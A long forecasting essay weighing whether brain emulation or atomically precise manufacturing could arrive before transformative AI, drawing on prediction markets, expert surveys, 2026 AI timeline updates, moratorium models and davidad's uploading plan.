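The Manifold market *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* shows a probability of 41%. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate.

The market uses Snodin's definition of complex APM and adds strict conditions. At least 99.9% of the atoms in both the machines and their products must match the design. The machines must work in a vacuum, perform a million operations a second, and feed larger systems that can make objects a metre across. A 100-kilogram system must make at least a kilogram of product a day.

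Snodin gave complex APM only a 50% chance of being possible. Combined with a 41% chance of arrival before 2040, that implies that engineers, whose best carbon structure so far has 18 atoms, have an 82% chance of building complex APM within about 13 years if it is possible. Snodin's own estimates imply a chance of arrival by 2040 nearer 1%. He gave advanced nanotechnology a 4–5% chance of arriving by then, and guessed that it would look like complex APM in only about a fifth of those cases. Including complex APM that was too expensive or too slow to count as advanced nanotechnology would raise the 1% figure, but surely not by 40 percentage points.

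The market price is poor evidence, because only about 13 people seem to have traded. Someone who thought the price was far too high could bet against it, but would have to tie up play money until 2040 to collect all the winnings. Some traders may also expect a generous judge, since the listed examples include systems that make graphene sheets, nanowires or proteins, which sound much closer to existing technology than a factory does. By contrast, one commenter on the market argues that chip makers have spent enormous sums on ever finer features, and that extending their progress does not lead to complex APM by 2040.

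### From arriving to speeding up AI

None of these forecasters gives a probability that emulation or APM will accelerate transformative AI this century. A few estimates are more relevant to that question than the dates are.

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median probability was 50% for a machine-learning system, 15% for a brain simulation and 10% for something else, such as a neuromorphic computer. The median for no such system ever existing was 20%. On average, respondents gave brain simulations nearly a quarter of the probability they assigned to conscious computers of any kind.

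A machine-learning system could transform the world without being conscious, and an emulation built decades later might still be the first digital mind. Several respondents reasoned this way, expecting emulations to come late but thinking them more likely to be conscious. The 15% therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that emulation reaches transformative ability before ordinary AI. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

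In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey begun in 2012, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. The answers don't show how likely respondents thought each approach was to succeed, or when. The survey's date estimates, with a median of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI, cover all approaches together.

Snodin thought that if advanced nanotechnology arrived within 20 years and before transformative AI, there would be about a 70% chance of very dramatic effects. Multiplying this by his 1–2% chance of such an arrival gives a rough estimate of 1%. That estimate includes new weapons and other upheavals as well as faster AI, and it only runs to around 2040. The chance over the rest of the century could be several times higher, but his median arrival date of 2110 does not help to estimate it, because he did not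 say how likely a later arrival was to come before transformative AI.

djbinder's estimate of 0.8 days gained for every $100 million concerns what AI developers might learn from emulation research. No similar calculation exists for finished emulations. To estimate their effect, a forecaster would need the chance that they arrive before other transformative AI, and then the chance that they are cheap, reliable and numerous enough to do useful research. Sandberg's simulation, Schons's essay and the survey of neuroscientists help estimate the first chance, but only when combined with a forecast for AI.

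## Which is likely to come first, transformative AI or these technologies?

A finished emulation or an atomically precise manufacturing (APM) factory can hasten transformative AI only if it arrives first, with enough time left for somebody to use it. It makes a difference only if

date it arrives + time needed to put it to use < date transformative AI would have come anyway

Getting from the first useful APM product to working AI chips might take three years, so APM could hasten an AI system that would otherwise arrive in 2035 only if that product existed by about 2032. Most published dates for a human emulation fall between the late 2040s and about 2125, and Snodin's median date for advanced nanotechnology, if it is possible, is 2110. Most current forecasts for AI are earlier than these dates, and some moved by years in the autumn of 2026.

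### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems have become useful researchers. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and more than 26% by August. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

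Early in the year Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best. Developers mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works, which they can test, and don't need a deep theory of why. An AI that tries thousands of ideas and borrows from neighbouring fields could find many improvements that people have missed.

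METR's findings also changed minds at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself very quickly with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is still too weak.

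Larger groups give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey of the LEAP panel, a group of experts and successful forecasters.

| Source of the forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
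| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
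| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

These forecasts cover different things, and none is exactly about transformative AI. AI that could automate all white-collar work would probably qualify if it cost about as much as human workers. The surveyed researchers also gave a median forecast of 2116 for the full automation of labour, but full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, which Karnofsky's definition does not.

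The later dates deserve less weight than the size of the groups behind them suggests. The 2047 figure comes from a survey done before most of the progress described above. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, with the forecasters who had the best records in geopolitics among the furthest off.

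The earliest dates are unstable, however. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the *AI 2027* team decided in February that progress was about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and moved their date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Nine months later, largely because of one METR report, they moved their expectations forward again.

Even so, emulation comes first in very few combinations of these forecasts. Schons's optimistic date, in the late 2040s, is about the same as the two latest medians in the table. Sandberg's median of 2064 and the neuroscientists' date of 2125 are later than every date in the table.

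### Snodin's sum with an 80% chance of AI by 2040

For nanotechnology, the effect of earlier AI is easy to calculate. Snodin's 3% chance that it follows transformative AI by 2040, in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, rests on a 16% chance of such AI by then. Somebody who finds Patel's argument mostly convincing might replace the 16% with 80% and keep Snodin's other two factors:

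80% × 50% × 40% = 16%

Nanotechnology is less likely to come first if transformative AI is expected sooner. Snodin gives an 84% chance that transformative AI does not arrive by 2040, and guesses a 1–2% chance that nanotechnology comes first. If the 84% falls to 20% and his guess shrinks in proportion, the guess becomes 0.2–0.5%.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Advanced nanotechnology follows it by 2040 | Advanced nanotechnology arrives first, by 2040 |
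|---|---|---|
| 16% (Snodin in 2022) | 3% | 1–2% |
| 50% (Erdil's median, if full automation counts) | 10% | 0.6–1.2% |
| 80% | 16% | 0.2–0.5% |
| 95% | 19% | 0.06–0.12% |

With Snodin's original numbers, nanotechnology comes first in roughly a third of the cases where it arrives by 2040. At 80%, that share is at most 3%.

The middle column may be too low in the lower rows. Snodin's 40% is the chance of developing nanotechnology in the time left before 2040 once transformative AI arrives, which would be 12 years if it arrived in 2028. Raising the 40% to 60% would raise the 16% to 24%. The last column is less certain, because Snodin's main route to early nanotechnology depends on powerful AI that is not yet transformative. People who expect fast progress expect such AI sooner, but they also expect transformative AI to follow it more quickly.

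### How AI could speed up emulation

If AI does arrive first, it could bring emulation much sooner. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, David Dalrymple (davidad) discusses this with Anders Sandberg and others. One participant ranks the tasks by how soon AI could speed them up. Tracing neurons in images is the easiest, and deep learning has done this since 2017. Next come modelling the nervous system, getting more information out of each image, and designing microscopes. Planning how to manufacture thousands of microscopes and keep them working is the hardest. The participants expect the main delays to come from building equipment, running experiments, and working out what a failed model has left out.

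The 2026 memo on emulation contains an estimate of how long this would take if human-level AI existed tomorrow and soon became much more capable. Chemistry and biology would set the pace:

1. Find the rules by which neurons change. Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, unless AI makes simulations cheap enough to replace some of the experiments.
2. Emulate a mouse. The team scans a whole mouse brain, builds the model and checks whether it behaves correctly. If each round of building and testing takes two months, a few rounds take half a year.
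3. Prepare the human brain. Each cubic millimetre spends four to five days in processing, mostly waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in. Even with unlimited robots, preparing the whole brain takes several weeks.
4. Image it. This takes a year with 16,000 fast microscopes, or a month with 192,000.

These steps mostly have to happen in order. A mouse test is not very informative until researchers know some of the rules, and nobody should slice up a person's brain until the method has worked on mice. Manufacturers could build the microscopes in the meantime.

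The memo's most optimistic total is about six months, assuming that the simulations mostly work, nothing fails on the first attempt, and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. Over a year is more realistic, and a cautious team might insist on emulating monkeys too. At the memo's figures for parts, $10 billion would buy 100,000 to 200,000 microscopes, enough to image a brain in one or two months. But manufacturers now make only a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year, so finishing in six months would also require them to expand their factories enormously.

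A year is therefore a sensible minimum rather than a forecast. AI that matched human scientists might take much longer, because it would not remove all the intellectual bottlenecks. Tests of long-term behaviour are also hard to shorten.

Funding emulation research now would hardly shorten this delay. According to the memo, if human-level AI is five years away, an extra $100 million would save about nine days, because the AI would soon redo or surpass most of the work.

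### What would slow APM after AI

It is easier to list the corresponding steps for APM than to estimate how long they will take. On the soft path, laboratories usually need days or weeks to make and purify each new protein before they can test it. On the hard path, they need new tool molecules, clean surfaces and very cold vacuum chambers.

Each generation of machines would also have to exist before it could build the next. Suppose the path from proteins to stiff machines had ten generations, and each took two months to build and test. The whole path would take 20 months even if AI designed every machine instantly.

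Checking for errors would be especially slow at the start. To show with 95% confidence that a machine makes fewer than one error in 100 million operations, engineers would have to watch it do about 300 million without an error. That would take 570 years for a microscope that makes one move a minute, but five minutes for a machine that does a million operations a second. Until the first fast machine worked, AI developers would therefore need thousands of slow machines working in parallel, or some way to predict errors without observing them.

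After that, machinery that copied itself could reach useful quantities within months.

APM might follow advanced AI faster than emulation does, for two reasons. The hard path to APM has no living cells that need months to mature, and a failed part is a small loss, whereas a failed human scan destroys a brain that nobody can replace. But APM might also never arrive, because an APM team might spend years looking for a machine that cannot exist, whereas an emulation team could copy a working brain.

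### If AI progress stalls

The order could be reversed if AI stopped improving before it became transformative. Some evidence suggests that AI is less capable in practice than the earliest forecasts imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data on real research tasks and finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from the benchmarks predicted.

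Progress may also be getting more expensive. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress now takes more research spending than the last. Patel himself agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack something important. He says that weak basic learning abilities still limit how productive they are, and he rejects the idea that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

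These are good reasons to doubt a date of 2027, but slower progress would not be enough for emulation to come first. AI would have to remain short of transformative for more than 20 years on Schons's optimistic date, or 38 years on Sandberg's median. It would be remarkable for progress to stall that long when developers have enormous budgets and are improving AI every few months. Emulation researchers would also have less help from AI during those years, making the optimistic date harder to meet.

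The stall would be visible long before then, because the tasks that AI can reliably do inside AI companies would stop getting longer for several years and investors would cut spending on new models. The end of 2028 is an earlier test. The newsletter article *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but says it would be surprising if nothing close existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down.

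Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would count against a stall: AI that completes several-week software projects without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's August figure of 26% measures something different, but it was rising far too fast to suggest a stall.

### If governments hold AI back

A moratorium on advanced AI could give emulation more time to arrive first. Calls for one have become more common. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists among its references the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 1 in 3 chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there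 is no slowdown. He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment improve.

How long a moratorium must last depends on when it starts. If governments froze AI at today's level, the freeze would probably have to last until the late 2040s or beyond. For the freeze to have an even chance of surviving 20 years, its chance of collapsing could be no higher than 3.4% a year. Countries would have to keep checking one another's data centres through many changes of government.

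If they waited until AI could do most of the neuroscience, the memo's one-year estimate would apply instead. Relying on this much shorter timeline would be far more dangerous, because several companies or countries would already have transformative or nearly transformative AI. They would have to use it for brain research while refusing to use it to build better AI.

The memo includes a simple model of this race. Suppose the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months. The chance that the moratorium lasts until emulation is ready is e^(−hT). If such moratoriums last a year on average and emulation takes a year, that chance is 37%. If they last five years on average and emulation still takes a year, it is 82%.

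If a moratorium ends at a rate of h per month and emulation takes T months, finishing Δ months earlier adds about hΔe^(−hT) to the chance of success. This gain is greatest when the average moratorium lasts as long as emulation takes. Even then, saving nine days by spending earlier would add less than one percentage point. The memo estimates only about a 1% chance that the world agrees on a moratorium and emulations are useful. That number is a guess, but a much larger one is hard to justify while the main governments have no agreement to stop.

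At least one leading developer also favours a slower pace. *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing frontier AI in late 2026. The essay proposed legislation and described steps the company had taken alone. A treaty between the United States and China, with inspections and a clear exemption for brain research, would be much stronger evidence that this scenario was happening. Without the exemption, a ban on superhuman minds might also cover fast emulations, and an effective ban would stop emulated researchers from building other AI.

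### davidad's plan for a crash programme

Emulation could instead come first if it received as much money as AI. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, davidad presented what he considered the first concrete plan that might produce "human uploads before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". The plan's goal is to speed up AI safety researchers by running them on computers, so that nobody would need to slow AI down.

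The plan depends on an argument about how little of the brain a scan must record:

- People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still.
- In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so any other fast signal must be electrical.
- Electrical signals in neurons depend on voltages across cell membranes.
- A scan therefore needs the membranes and synapses, including the proteins that control their electrical behaviour, but can ignore gene regulation and most other chemistry inside the cell.

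davidad thinks there are probably at least dozens of importantly different membrane proteins. Recording how many of each sit at every part of every neuron is, in his view, the likeliest obstacle, and he gives about a 70% chance that it will block the plan. X-rays from a synchrotron might scan a whole human brain in about a year, but they can distinguish very few kinds of protein. Expansion microscopy can distinguish more but is slower. Chemists might get round this by washing out one set of fluorescent labels and adding another many times, or by joining several colours into a single label.

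To test the method, davidad would use organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid while it was alive, scan it after death, and check whether a model built from the scan produced the same activity. This is a good first test because it would be cheap to repeat. But an organoid performs no recognisable task, so researchers could not tell whether the model had kept a skill or a memory.

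The other participants raise more objections. Glial cells also affect signals, and davidad gives a 30% chance that they will be an obstacle. Small pieces of brain may behave differently without signals from the rest of the brain. The project might also fail because researchers keep adjusting their models until the models fit the data for the wrong reasons.

Another weakness is that the argument from reaction times covers only fast thinking. Learning depends on genes and newly made proteins, which the plan would ignore. An emulation without them might answer a question, but it could not work on a research problem for months. It also would not run thousands of times faster than a person on present-day chips.

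More money would still help. Emulation probably receives only tens of millions of dollars a year, so a billion-dollar programme would be 10 to 50 times current spending. The memo concedes that funding on the scale of AI's could bring emulation forward considerably. If such a programme met davidad's 2040 date, it would finish around Erdil's median date for full automation. Unless AI stalls, a crash programme is therefore the only way emulation might plausibly beat a current mainstream AI forecast.

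There is little sign of a crash programme to emulate the brain. Flourish's $500 million is mainly for finding the brain's algorithms, which would help brain-inspired AI at least as much as emulation. A crash programme would order thousands of microscopes, produce a fly or zebrafish emulation that learned, and map a whole mouse brain well before 2035. Investors who wanted transformative minds quickly would presumably keep choosing AI, which already earns money.

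### If AI brings APM early

AI that falls short of transformative could speed up APM enough for APM-built chips to help develop transformative AI. This is Snodin's main scenario for early nanotechnology. The first useful APM product would have to exist about three years before transformative AI. If Patel is right about 2030, that means 2027, which is almost certainly too soon. Erdil's median would move the deadline to about 2037.

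Snodin expects plenty of warning before advanced nanotechnology arrives. In the typical case, he thinks the field would look rather like AI does today for many years, with large companies and university laboratories working openly. In 2022, by contrast, he estimated that only $10–100 million a year went to research aimed reasonably well at advanced nanotechnology. If a government tried to develop the technology in secret, outsiders might notice that the relevant academics had suddenly stopped publishing. Apart from help from AI, the most likely surprise would be unexpectedly fast progress with scanning probe microscopes.

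Atomically precise manufacturing would also require CBN's 7% error rate to fall by many orders of magnitude and its structures to grow from 18 atoms to many thousands. On the soft path, a protein machine that built a working part for another machine would be a much better sign of progress than another well-designed protein.

However, an AI capable of solving these problems would probably also be good at AI research. It could test a new training method in hours or days, while a new molecular machine would take weeks to test. Developers who wanted better AI would usually set it to work on software first. They would have a strong reason to choose APM only if better software had stopped helping and a shortage of chips had become the main limit on AI progress. Even then, they might get more computing power sooner by having the AI improve ordinary chips, which factories already know how to make.
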